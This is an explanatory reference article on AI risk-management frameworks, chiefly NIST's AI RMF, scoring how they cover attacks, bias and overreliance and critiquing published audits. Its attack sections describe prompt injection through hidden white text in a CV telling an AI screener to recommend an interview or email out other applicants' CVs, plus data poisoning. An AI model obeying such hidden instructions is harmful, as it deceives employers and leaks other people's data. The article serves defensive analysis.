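# AI risk-management frameworks: how well they cover adversarial attacks, bias and overreliance, and how to assess overreliance

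## What AI risk frameworks are, and the three risks at issue

An AI risk-management framework is a document that sets out how an organisation can find, assess, treat and monitor the risks of the AI systems it builds or uses. Governments, regulators and standards bodies publish them. Many organisations have adopted the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Congress called for it in a 2020 law, and NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023.

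NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) presents the framework as a voluntary resource for organisations of any size in any sector. It defines an AI system broadly, as roughly any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given objective, which includes both spam filters and chatbots. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, so a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have similar weight.

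Organisations already had plenty of standards for the risks of ordinary software, but NIST argues for a separate framework because AI poses distinct risks. The data behind an AI system can change over time and alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to understand. The systems and their settings are complex enough that failures can go unnoticed. The results depend not only on the code but also on who operates the system and in what social setting. Two firms can therefore run identical software and carry quite different risks if only one firm's staff check its output.

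### An employer with a CV-screening tool

A hypothetical employer receives 12,000 job applications a year and has 20 recruiters, which comes to 600 applications each. A tool built on a language model (software that has learned from large amounts of text to read and produce language) reads every CV and recommends either advancing or rejecting the applicant. A recruiter sees each recommendation and makes the final decision.

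This arrangement puts a recruiter between every recommendation and every applicant, but that protects applicants only if the recruiter sometimes disagrees with the tool.

### Govern, Map, Measure, Manage

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions, each function into categories, and each category into subcategories. Each subcategory briefly states an outcome the organisation should reach. There are 72 subcategories: 19 under Govern, 18 under Map, 22 under Measure and 13 under Manage.

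Govern covers responsibility and policy, and it applies throughout the other three functions. The employer would name an executive responsible for the tool, train the recruiters, keep an inventory of the AI systems in use and decide in advance how to retire one safely.

Map covers the tool's context: what it is for, whom it affects, which laws apply and where its competence ends. For example, it may work well on CVs for office jobs but be untested on applications for warehouse work. After this step, NIST expects an organisation to know enough to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead, and deciding not to use AI is a legitimate result.

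Under Measure, the employer tests the tool before deployment and regularly afterwards. Subcategory MEASURE 2.7 concerns security and resilience, and MEASURE 2.11 concerns fairness and bias. The employer should also write down any risk that it will not or cannot measure.

Under Manage, the employer acts on the findings by ranking the risks and then reducing, transferring, avoiding or accepting each one. The employer also needs a way to switch the tool off, a person responsible for doing so, and a procedure for telling the people affected when something goes wrong.

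Organisations may choose which of the 72 outcomes to pursue and may perform the functions in any order, although NIST expects most to start with Govern and then move to Map.

One subcategory, MAP 3.5, reads in part: "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented". The employer can easily define and document these processes by writing a page stating that recruiters read the CV before they look at the recommendation, that they may overrule the tool, and that a colleague rechecks a sample of rejections. Assessing the processes is harder, and NIST doesn't specify a test, a number of cases or a pass mark. One employer could report achieving MAP 3.5 after asking three recruiters whether they always read the CV and filing their answer that they do. Another could report the same after slipping known wrong recommendations into the queue and counting how many the recruiters catch.

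This is partly deliberate, because a framework meant for every sector cannot reasonably set a pass mark for CV screening. But it means that even when a framework has a subcategory on a risk and an organisation honestly reports achieving it, readers still cannot tell how well the organisation controls that risk.

### Guidance, standards and law

People in the field use "framework" for several kinds of document, some voluntary and some legally binding. Voluntary guidance, such as the AI RMF, is advice that an organisation may adopt in whole or in part, and it does not lead to certification. A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. The one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. A law, such as the European Union's AI Act, binds everyone within its scope. A harmonised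 standard is a European standard that, once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, gives those who follow it a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. Conformity means meeting the stated requirements of a standard or law, which does not guarantee safety.

The documents also differ in what they govern. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares the three best-known ones. It finds that the AI RMF covers the activity of managing risk across a system's life, ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation and its management system, and the AI Act covers a particular AI system and each company's role in supplying or using it. In the employer's case, an ISO auditor would look for a working process for assessing AI systems in general, while a European regulator would ask about this CV tool, because employment is one of the areas where the Act treats AI systems as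 high-risk.

Consultants and compliance teams often draw up tables that match the clauses of one document to the articles of another. Dhiman argues that these tables are useful but make the three documents look interchangeable. This seems right, because an employer can have an excellent process for assessing its systems and still have a bad system.

### "Super intelligence" in US documents

American government documents from late 2026 use the term "super intelligence", or SI, because President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to write it in place of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that SI covers whatever US law already defines as AI, and that the order exempts older rules, contracts and grants.

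The term "superintelligence" (SI) may mislead readers, because it usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. The federal documents are not about such an intellect, and both the employer's CV tool and a spam filter would count as SI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, defines the term in a footnote to its framework for bank examiners. The footnote cites the statutory definition of AI and adds "the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology, which an examiner may find hard to inspect.

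Usage remains mixed. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on several departments' websites, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency has since retitled, still links to an "AI Risk Management Framework". The draft successor to the AI RMF, which NIST (2026) announced on 9 December 2026, is called SI RMF 2.0. It keeps the four functions and the 72 subcategories, as gHale (2026) reported in *AI Risk Management Framework Updated*. A search for current NIST material therefore needs to cover both names.

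### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to use an AI system's inputs, training data or connected tools to make it fail or leak information. In the main text of the AI RMF, NIST (2023) lists the common concerns as adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make a model err), data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), and the theft of models or training data through the system's access points. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft NIST taxonomy (Hamin, 2026), classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

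The employer is exposed to several of these attacks, and the easiest requires no technical skill. An applicant adds a line to her CV in white type on a white background, instructing any AI system that reads it to recommend an interview. A recruiter can't see the line, but the tool reads it in the extracted text and recommends "advance". Security specialists call it prompt injection when a language model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. A more patient attacker might tamper with the records of past hiring decisions, if the employer uses them to adjust the tool, or try to get the tool to reveal other applicants' details.

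These are attacks because they are intentional. A CV with an unusual layout can scramble the extracted text and produce an equally wrong recommendation, but that is an ordinary error, and the employer can estimate how often it happens by running the tool on old CVs. The same test would show little about attacks, because if the old CVs came from honest applicants, the tool could handle every one correctly and still fail on the first CV with hidden white text. Attackers also adapt, so once the employer filters out white text, someone will use very small text.

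### Bias

Bias in an AI system means systematic differences in its results between groups of people that the task cannot justify. For example, if people in one group are less likely to hold a driving licence, a hiring tool that rejects applicants without one will reject a larger share of that group. The difference is justified when the employer is hiring drivers, but it is bias when the employer is hiring accountants, who don't need to drive for their work.

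AI systems can be biased without anyone intending it. A hiring tool that marks applicants down for employment gaps will more often reject people who have taken long parental leave, most of whom are women, even if it has no information about sex or children. NIST distinguishes three sources of bias and stresses that each can arise without prejudice. Systemic bias comes from institutions and the wider society, for instance from an employer's decades of promoting people with unbroken careers. Computational and statistical bias often stems from unrepresentative samples. For example, a model whose training data included few CVs from graduates of foreign universities may assess such CVs badly. Human-cognitive bias comes from how people perceive the information an AI system gives them and fill in what is missing.

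NIST's human-cognitive category is broad enough to include automation bias, people's tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves. Although it is called a bias, it need not involve any difference between groups, and it belongs with overreliance, as one of its causes.

NIST adds that a system with balanced results can still be unfair if people with disabilities cannot use it. The tool might advance men and women at the same rate even though a blind applicant cannot use the employer's online form to submit a CV.

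### Overreliance

Overreliance means accepting an automated system's output when it is wrong and the user could have known it was wrong. For example, a recruiter overrelies on a screening tool by following its recommendation to reject an applicant whose CV plainly shows the five years' experience the job requires. A recruiter who follows the tool's advice about an applicant with a forged degree certificate has made a mistake, but has not overrelied on the tool if no recruiter could have spotted the forgery.

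Overreliance is a failure to correct the AI's mistakes. Every AI system produces some wrong output, and the employer has assigned recruiters to catch it, but they might not. Suppose, for illustration, that one recommendation in twenty is wrong. That makes 600 wrong recommendations a year, or 30 per recruiter, mixed in with 570 right ones. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation would be right 95% of the time, save hours of reading, and learn from experience to trust the tool more.

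Recruiters also get some feedback when they and the tool wrongly advance a weak applicant, but almost none when they wrongly reject a strong one. An interviewer soon notices the weak applicant, while the strong one goes to work somewhere else and the employer never hears of it.

### Why one remedy will not do for all three

All three risks can have the same visible result, that a suitable person does not get an interview, but the employer has to look for each cause in a different place. Evidence of an attack is in the input, here the CV of whoever got the interview instead. Bias seldom shows in a single CV, because each rejection may look defensible on its own, so the employer has to compare results for whole groups. To detect overreliance, the employer has to know when the tool was wrong and check what recruiters did in those cases.

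A remedy for one risk can leave another in place. NIST makes a related point when it describes highly secure but unfair systems as undesirable. A filter for hidden text would not help the applicants with career gaps. Careful recruiters would not necessarily help them either, since each recruiter sees 600 individual CVs and no totals, and may well favor unbroken careers as the tool does.

The risks also compound one another. The white text in the CV gets its author a recommendation, but she gets the interview only if a recruiter accepts that recommendation with her unimpressive CV open on the screen.

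## What a comprehensive framework must contain, and how to test for it

Most organisations already manage risk, so the employer might reasonably ask whether its existing procedures would cover the CV tool. Large organisations usually practise enterprise risk management, in which departments report what could go wrong, someone estimates how likely and how damaging each event would be, and executives use the estimates to decide where to spend money. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance on doing this for technology. The guidance describes risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can weigh them against non-technical risks, and it treats super intelligence as another technology alongside cybersecurity and privacy.

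The OCC takes a similar approach with banks. In its framework, it tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate category of risk, and it doesn't require banks to define a separate appetite for SI risk. This is sensible, because a bank that unlawfully refuses loans has a compliance problem whether a clerk or a model refused them. But someone still has to estimate the risks, and the usual methods miss things in AI. The OCC evidently agrees, since its framework describes sixteen components with considerations specific to SI. Its existing guidance on model risk applies only to models that are neither generative (producing text or images, for example) nor agentic (acting on their own).

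### What ordinary risk management misses

Testers check ordinary software against a specification. If an online form must refuse files over 10 megabytes, they upload an 11-megabyte file. No comparable rule defines a good CV, and the language model learned its behaviour from text, so the employer can only sample that behaviour by running the tool on CVs for which it knows the right answer. Even that answer is open to dispute. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the Playbook (the online collection of suggested actions that accompanies the AI RMF), gives "hireability" as an example of something that nobody can observe directly and for which developers substitute an indicator. If the indicator is "our managers hired this person", the tool may predict past hiring decisions very well but still be bad at identifying good employees. A framework therefore has to require tests on realistic cases, in conditions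 close to actual use, with a statement of how uncertain the results are and evidence that the indicator measures what it should.

To deal with hidden text, a framework has to require that someone deliberately attack the system through the channels open to any ordinary user. Cybersecurity relies heavily on keeping unauthorised people out, but an employer invites the applicant who hides white text in her CV to upload the file, and the file contains no virus. The *SAFEAI Full Report* from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for federal agencies, warns that AI brings new routes of attack into the agencies' computer systems. NIST has also started to adapt its general Cybersecurity Framework. A December 2025 draft applies three AI focus areas to the framework's existing outcomes, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial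 Intelligence*.

Average error rates can also hide failures that are concentrated in one group. Suppose 1,200 of the employer's 12,000 applicants have foreign degrees, and the tool is wrong about 240 of them and about 360 of the other 10,800. Management sees an overall error rate of 5%, but the rate is 20% for applicants with foreign degrees and 3.3% for everyone else. NIST recommends looking for "pockets of failures" as well as averaging across test cases, and suggests breaking results down by characteristics such as race, age, gender, ability and region. A framework has to require results by group and make the user decide in advance which groups to compare.

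Assessing the tool alone is also not enough, because the harm depends on what recruiters do with its output. If recruiters catch 80% of the tool's 600 errors a year, 120 wrong decisions reach applicants. If they catch 10%, 540 do. A framework therefore has to require testing people and the software together. NIST touches on this by including "human-AI configurations" among the things an organisation should track.

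A framework must also require an organisation that uses an AI tool to get notice of changes from the vendor and to repeat its tests after each one. Suppose an employer tests a tool in March and the vendor switches to a newer language model in June. The screens look the same, but the March results no longer describe the product in use. NIST's subcategories GOVERN 6.1 and 6.2 call for policies on third-party risks and contingency plans for third-party failures, but neither mentions updates, and an update that works as the vendor intended isn't a failure. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

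Finally, the employer might let the tool send rejection emails and book interviews. It then becomes an agent, meaning software that carries out actions itself, and no recruiter has to agree first. The OCC points out that technical sophistication is a poor guide to the risk, since a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. An attack can also do more harm when the tool is an agent. Hidden text that once produced a favourable recommendation could now get the applicant an interview, or make the tool email out other people's CVs. NIST's new draft taxonomy of attacks (2026) focuses on agents. A framework has to require a list of permitted actions, a block on all others, human approval for actions that are hard to undo, and a way to stop the agent.

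### The coverage test

A generous reader could find all of these requirements in almost any framework, since words like "appropriate testing" stretch a long way. The coverage test is meant to be harder to satisfy. It puts six yes-or-no questions to one framework about one risk at a time:

1. Does the framework name and define the risk? A general word such as "trustworthy" isn't enough.
2. Does it call for a specific action? Two organisations that follow it should end up doing recognisably similar things.
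3. Does it give a way of measuring the risk? It must name something that the user can count, time or compare.
4. Does it set an acceptance level, or tell the user to set one? Either will do.
5. Does it tell the user to repeat the check, both while the system is in use and after changes? A yes needs both.
6. Does it call for someone independent to check the result? A colleague qualifies if he or she did not build the system.

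Few clauses define their own terms, so it is fair to read a clause together with the general passages that apply to it, but not with passages about a different risk.

For each yes, the assessor should also record the force of the wording. Wording is binding if an organisation must follow it to comply with a law or obtain a certificate, advisory if the document recommends it to users in general, and optional if the document offers it as one idea among several. The score excludes force because a precise suggestion and a vague obligation fail in different ways. An organisation may ignore the suggestion, and may satisfy the obligation with very little work.

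This test was devised for this reference, and nobody has validated it. Its scores are not comparable with those in published audits of the frameworks, which use other criteria. It gives all six questions equal weight, although a missing acceptance level probably matters more than a loose definition. A framework can also get a yes for a bad measure, so a yes is weak evidence of quality.

Above all, the test cannot show whether harm falls when organisations adopt a framework. It scores only wording, and an organisation can adopt an excellent framework and never apply it. Measuring the effect on harm would require comparing outcomes, such as wrongful rejections, in similar organisations with and without the framework. Public records are a poor basis for that comparison. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classified 133 cases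 reported between May and November 2025 to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Misuse accounted for 81 and unreliable outputs for 36. Very few concerned bias, and Huwyler suspects that companies don't disclose such failures. A framework that led organisations to disclose more failures could therefore appear to increase them.

### Scoring MEASURE 2.7

The AI RMF deals with adversarial attacks mainly in subcategory MEASURE 2.7, under which an AI system's "security and resilience – as identified in the map function – are evaluated and documented". When this subcategory is read with the passages that apply to it, the answer to four of the six questions is yes.

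| Question | Answer | Where the wording is | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk named and defined | Yes | Main text of the AI RMF | Advisory |
| Specific action | Yes | Playbook | Optional |
| Way of measuring | Yes | Playbook | Optional |
| Acceptance level, or duty to set one | No | | |
| Repeated in use and after changes | No | | |
| Independent check | Yes | MEASURE 1.3 | Advisory |

The clause doesn't mention attacks, but the main text of the AI RMF lists the common ones. It defines a secure system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through protection against unauthorised access and use. This definition fits attacks by people with permission to use the system less well, such as a job applicant who manipulates a screening model through their CV. NIST's description of resilience covers these cases because it includes "unexpected or adversarial use" of a model.

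"Evaluated", like "assessed" in MAP 3.5, is too vague to count as a specific action, because emailing the vendor a questionnaire would satisfy it. The answer is still yes because NIST's Playbook suggests running red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers, and keeping a written record of the conditions they tried and the results.

The Playbook also gets a yes for measurement, but only narrowly. Its examples include the rate of anomalous events, the time taken to respond to an incident, and "time-to-bypass", or how long an attacker needs to get past a safeguard. It doesn't specify how many attacks to try, and its examples leave out the attack success rate, which the employer would probably want first.

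The hardest item to score is whether the AI RMF requires organisations to set an acceptance level. MAP 1.5 calls for them to determine their risk tolerances, and NIST's Playbook suggests, under the Manage function, responding to measured risks in light of those tolerances. Someone scoring the AI RMF as a whole might give it credit for this. But a tolerance can be as general as "we accept little legal risk", and neither MEASURE 2.7 nor its suggested actions call for turning it into a limit on successful attacks. Suppose the employer's testers hid instructions in 100 CVs and the tool followed them in 90. The employer could record that result, keep using the tool, and still have evaluated and documented its security, as MEASURE 2.7 calls for.

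NIST's guidance only partly meets the requirement for repetition, which counts as a no in this test. Its general call for testing "regularly while in operation" covers a system in use. Elsewhere, the Playbook suggests testing for changes in models over time, which might alert the employer to the vendor's switch in June. But neither MEASURE 2.7 nor its suggested actions call for a new round of attacks after a change.

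MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. This is a reasonable safeguard for a company that builds its own AI, but a weak one for the employer, which bought the tool, because the rule does not exclude the manager who chose it and wants it to succeed.

The provisions behind the four yes answers are not binding, and two of them appear only in the Playbook. An employer that never reads it would have a definition of the risk and a person to check the test, but no specific test to carry out.

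These scores are for version 1.0. The draft SI RMF 2.0 is open for comment until 8 February 2027, and NIST plans to update the Playbook after revising the framework. Anyone relying on the result should therefore score the clause again once the new texts are final.

### Should a framework be general or prescriptive?

Huwyler regards this kind of looseness as a defect of the whole field, writing that the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act "mandate that risk be assessed but do not prescribe how". ISO/IEC 42001, for example, requires a risk assessment but lets the organisation choose the method.

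There is a good case for leaving fixed tests and thresholds out of the AI RMF, which NIST meant for any user and any use. A success rate for attacks that is tolerable in a spam filter could be disastrous in software that controls a power station, and a ten-person charity can't run the tests that a bank can. NIST also warns that the framework's actions are not a checklist, and people given a fixed list of tests may stop thinking once they have passed them.

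General wording also stays applicable for longer. When NIST published the AI RMF, few organisations were using language models, and the framework's list of common attacks doesn't mention prompt injection. If NIST had prescribed one test for each attack on the list, an employer's system could have passed them all and still been fooled by a prompt injection hidden in white text. The framework's general term "evaluated" covers prompt injection without amendment. The draft of version 2.0 also suggests that the general wording has lasted. It adds material on generative and agentic AI but is compatible with version 1.0, and gHale reports that existing users won't need to change their activities much.

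These are strong arguments against writing a number into a general framework, but much weaker ones against telling users to choose their own. A framework could tell users to choose a measure of resistance to attack, decide before testing what result they will accept, and not deploy the system if it does worse. That instruction would suit a charity and a power station equally well, and it wouldn't have become outdated since 2023. NIST already has something close to it for safety. Under MEASURE 2.6, organisations evaluate the system "regularly" and demonstrate that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". NIST could have put the same words in the next subcategory, MEASURE 2.7, without making the framework less general.

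A user that sets its own limit can set a lax one. An employer might, for example, accept a limit that lets half of all hidden instructions work. But it would have to put that figure in writing, where an auditor, a regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer might read it, and most managers would be reluctant to sign it. Regulators and professional bodies can also set limits for their sectors, and NIST advises organisations to follow these where they exist. The coverage test therefore lets a framework leave the figure to its users, because they vary, as long as it requires them to set one.

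## What audits of the frameworks have found, and how far to trust them

Scoring MEASURE 2.7 with the coverage test assesses only one clause. Several research teams have examined many frameworks, and an employer choosing between frameworks will soon come across their findings, such as that the average document mentions 34% of AI risks or that NIST's framework fails to address 69% of them. The 34% figure is sound but matters less to the employer than it seems to. The 69% figure does not measure the share of AI risks that NIST's framework fails to address, although its wording suggests that it does.

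### Counting which risks the documents mention

In 2024 researchers at MIT and several partner institutions published the AI Risk Repository, a database of risks listed by earlier authors. According to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, the researchers searched more than 17,000 records, found 43 documents that classify AI risks, and extracted over 700 risks from them. They sorted these risks into seven domains and 23 subdomains and counted how many each document mentioned.

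The average document mentioned 34% of the subdomains, or about eight of the 23. The most thorough one mentioned 70%, and nearly a quarter mentioned less than 20%. Discrimination and toxicity came up in 71% of documents, privacy and security in 68%, and human-computer interaction in only 41%.

The 41% figure probably overstates how many documents discussed overreliance. The domain has two subdomains, one for overreliance and unsafe use and one for loss of human agency and autonomy, so a document that discussed only the second would still count. The 68% figure for security has the same problem. Its domain includes leaks of private information, which 61% of documents mentioned, so it is weak evidence of how many mentioned attacks.

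The 34% figure is not a grade, because the 23 subdomains cover nearly every risk listed in the collection, from weapons to the welfare of AI systems, and a framework for CV screening can safely leave out both. The 43 documents were also classifications of risk, which don't necessarily include guidance on managing the risks they list.

The MIT group later turned to laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) covers over 950 of them from AGORA, an archive maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. By April 2026, they had extended the work to over 1,000 documents (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance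 Landscape*, 2026).

In its current results, the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, lists security vulnerabilities and attacks among the five risks covered by the most documents. The five least-covered risks include AI welfare, environmental harm and risks from several AI systems interacting. Discrimination and overreliance fall somewhere between the two groups.

The finding that attacks get a lot of attention is plausible, but the ratings need to be read with care. The model was checked against reviewers on only six documents before it rated a thousand. It could have agreed with them on all six and still be poor at recognising overreliance if few of those documents dealt with it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that a systematic validation is still under way and calls the patterns in its snapshot of 23 March 2026 indicative. It also found that the model tends to overstate coverage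 when documents contain general language about governance, which makes it harder to tell which documents go beyond such language.

The mapping also depends on which documents AGORA includes. Most come from the United States, and only 44% of the binding laws currently apply, while 43% are defunct and 12% are proposals, according to a summary of the April update in the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven. AGORA also leaves out laws of general applicability. The *Documentation* from the Emerging Technology Observatory, the part of CSET that runs the archive, gives civil rights law as an example. But the main US federal law against hiring discrimination is a civil rights law, and it applies whether or not employers use AI, so the mapping probably understates how much the law deals with bias.

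### Why a mention is weak coverage

Suppose the hypothetical employer compares two documents. The first has one relevant sentence, which advises users to consider risks "such as attacks, bias and overreliance". The second doesn't mention bias or overreliance, but tells users to hide instructions in 100 CVs, set a limit on how many may succeed, and repeat the test after every update. Counting the risks mentioned would give the first document three points and the second document one. But the employer could follow the first document fully without changing anything, while the test in the second would at least show whether instructions hidden in white text work.

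Mentioning a risk isn't enough for a yes on the first question of the coverage test, which also requires a definition. Counting mentions is more useful for finding gaps. A document that never mentions overreliance is unlikely to contain a test for it, so the absence of a mention is fairly good evidence of a gap. There are exceptions, as with NIST's word "evaluated" and prompt injection.

Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, used a scale that separates mentioning a risk from acting on it. An instrument got 0 for leaving a risk out, 1 for referring to it, 2 for including some provisions to reduce it, and 3 for including provisions with enforcement. The average across 21 instruments and 29 risks was 0.64, which is lower than the score of 1 an instrument would get for only mentioning every risk.

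This scale is better, but only one person applied it, and another rater might well draw the line between 1 and 2 elsewhere. The average also includes economic and societal risks, which Franklin found almost entirely unaddressed, so the average for attacks or bias alone could be much higher. Because a 3 requires enforcement, a voluntary framework could hardly score above 2, however precise its instructions.

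Tables that match clauses across frameworks have a similar weakness. The frameworks have different ideas of risk, as Dhiman points out, and a row headed "risk assessment" hides that difference. Under the EU's AI Act, the employer's tool is high-risk mainly because employment is on its list of high-risk areas, while under the AI RMF the employer has to work out how risky the tool is where it is used.

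### A line-by-line audit of three frameworks

Reading the frameworks closely should give better evidence than counting topics. For *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025), five researchers read three documents line by line: the NIST AI RMF with its Playbook; a risk toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO); and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a voluntary checklist from 2020.

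Working separately, each researcher noted every recommendation or policy that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. They then compared notes and dropped the items they could not agree on. This left 136 "concerns": 78 about NIST, 30 about the ICO toolkit and 28 about ALTAI. They assigned each concern a root cause, such as an under-defined process or an ambiguous specification, and rated its probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4. The two ratings together put each concern at one of four levels, from low to extremely high.

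The readers agreed well. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.84 and 0.90 for the three documents, and the team treats 0.8 as high. This is good evidence that trained readers find the same passages troublesome, but not that those passages lead to successful attacks.

The team then had four industry experts review a subset of the concerns, weighted towards the more serious ones and limited so that the survey would take about an hour. A concern was kept if at least three experts accepted it, and they could accept one as "plausible" without having come across it. The team asked them whether an organisation that adhered strictly to the standard "without additional measures" would be vulnerable. Few organisations are in that position, since most already have some ordinary cybersecurity.

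The experts' review led the team to exclude twelve concerns, nine of them about NIST. For those nine, the experts thought that AI and cybersecurity specialists could handle the vague passages safely. That may well be true, but it doesn't help a recruitment department that has no such specialists.

The audit raised 78 concerns about NIST's framework, nearly three times as many as about ALTAI, but these counts don't show how much worse one framework is than the other. The NIST material covers more ground, as Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge, and a document with more suggestions gives auditors more to object to. The audit is also dated, because it ended in May 2024, two months before NIST published its Generative AI Profile. Dhiman describes this companion to the AI RMF as proposing more than two hundred actions, which an employer whose tool runs on a language model would want in the comparison.

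### What the headline percentages measure

The audit's headline figures come from its "compliance-security gap". In the abstract, Madhavan and colleagues write that NIST "fails to address 69.23 percent of identified risks". The gap is 80% for the ICO toolkit and 75% for ALTAI.

The team calculates the gap by dividing the number of concerns rated high or extremely high by the total number of concerns found. Because the calculation counts only flaws, a gap of 70% does not mean that a framework leaves 70% of risks unaddressed. A framework with a single flaw, rated high, would have a gap of 100%, while one with 500 serious flaws and 500 trivial ones would have a gap of 50%.

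The percentages also disagree with the audit's own counts:

| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Gap from these counts | Published gap | Serious concerns needed for the published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% | 54 |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% | 24 |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% | 21 |

The ICO toolkit is clearly the worst and NIST the best on the published figures, but the recomputed figures show no meaningful difference between them. The discussion section of *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* adds another inconsistency by giving NIST's gap as 56.41%, which would be 44 concerns out of 78.

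The abstract of the July 2025 revision still gives 69.23% and 80%, so a correction in that version doesn't explain the difference. The excluded concerns don't explain it either. Without them the totals would be 69, 28 and 27, and no whole number of concerns out of those totals gives the published percentages (80% of 28 is 22.4). The published totals may already leave out the excluded concerns, but adding them back doesn't give the percentages either.

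A more likely cause is that the paper uses two definitions of "high". Its formula counts concerns with "likely" probability and "moderate" severity as high, but its risk matrix rates them medium. If five NIST concerns, five ICO concerns and four ALTAI concerns had those ratings, that would exactly account for the published gaps. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain the 56%.

One of the tables mistakenly swaps two rows, giving ALTAI, the EU's checklist, 78 concerns and NIST 28. The detailed sections and the breakdown by root cause both support 28 for ALTAI and 78 for NIST. A reader who looked only at the table would think ALTAI had attracted by far the most objections.

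The other metrics also have problems. The "root cause vulnerability score" is the share of a framework's total risk score that comes from one root cause. Madhavan and colleagues report an average of 0.33 for ALTAI and 0.25 for the other two frameworks, and they take the higher figure as a sign that ALTAI's weaknesses are concentrated in particular areas. But the shares for any framework add up to 1, so their average is always 1 divided by the number of root causes, whatever severity ratings the auditors gave. ALTAI's average is higher because its concerns have three root causes, while the NIST and ICO concerns have four.

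The "attack vector potential index" is supposed to measure exposure to attack. For each root cause, the team multiplies its share of the concerns by its share of the total risk score, and then adds up the results. The two shares must be nearly equal, because squaring the first one reproduces the published figures to two decimal places. ALTAI's concerns consist of 19 under-defined processes, 5 ambiguous specifications and 4 data vulnerabilities:

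(19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² = 0.51

The same sum gives 0.29 for NIST, whose concerns divide by root cause into 32, 20, 16 and 10, and 0.30 for the ICO toolkit, with 11, 9, 8 and 2. Economists use this sum of squares to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Here it measures how far a few root causes dominate the list of concerns, which is unrelated to exposure. If the auditors had found another 19 ambiguous specifications in ALTAI, its index would have fallen to about 0.43, even though they would have thought the checklist worse.

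The discussion section also gives root-cause scores of 8.50 and 5.79 and an attack index of 4.23. Neither measure can exceed 1 under the paper's definitions, so these values presumably come from earlier formulas.

The "risk severity index" is more reliable. It averages probability times severity, out of a maximum of 20, and comes to 10.5 for NIST, 10.1 for the ICO toolkit and 9.2 for ALTAI. But it depends on guesses about how often a vague sentence will lead to a breach, and those guesses could easily account for differences this small.

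The percentages have been repeated without their definition. In *Security-First AI Governance*, their slides for a July workshop, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) state that "60–80% of high-risk AI vulnerabilities remain unaddressed". They concede in the same slides that the audit covers written frameworks and not what organisations do with them.

A claim about past incidents became stronger in a similar way. The paper cites a news story whose headline refers to 55 "AI incidents" in 2023, but describes them as an increase of 55 in AI-related security breaches. The slides describe them as 55 breaches of compliant systems.

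### What survives

This arithmetic doesn't affect the passages that the auditors marked, which anyone can look up and judge. The incidents cited alongside them are less useful. All of those in the NIST part of *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, such as the 2015 theft of data from the insurer Anthem and the 2017 Cloudflare leak, happened before NIST published its framework, the AI RMF, in January 2023. They show that poor security does harm, but they can't show that following the AI RMF leads to poor security.

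The best examples are undefined terms. The auditors object that NIST leaves "acceptable limits" undefined, so two developers could read the phrase very differently. The coverage test finds a similar gap in MEASURE 2.7, which includes no instruction to set a limit on successful attacks. The auditors also note that NIST does not specify when a system or component "exceeds risk tolerances". An employer could therefore agree that it should withdraw the CV tool if the risk became too high, but keep using it without ever deciding what level of risk was too high.

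The ICO toolkit recommends "appropriate" technical measures against bias, and ALTAI calls for "state-of-the-art" data protection, but neither explains what would qualify. An organisation could therefore buy almost any product and report that it had followed the advice.

The audit also usefully identifies missing procedures. The ICO toolkit suggests that organisations map how personal data moves through a system, but doesn't require it. For the employer, such a map would show whether the vendor keeps copies of applicants' CVs. The auditors also found that NIST's guidance on retiring third-party systems is often unclear. This matters because an employer retiring the vendor's system would have to get those CVs back or have the vendor delete them.

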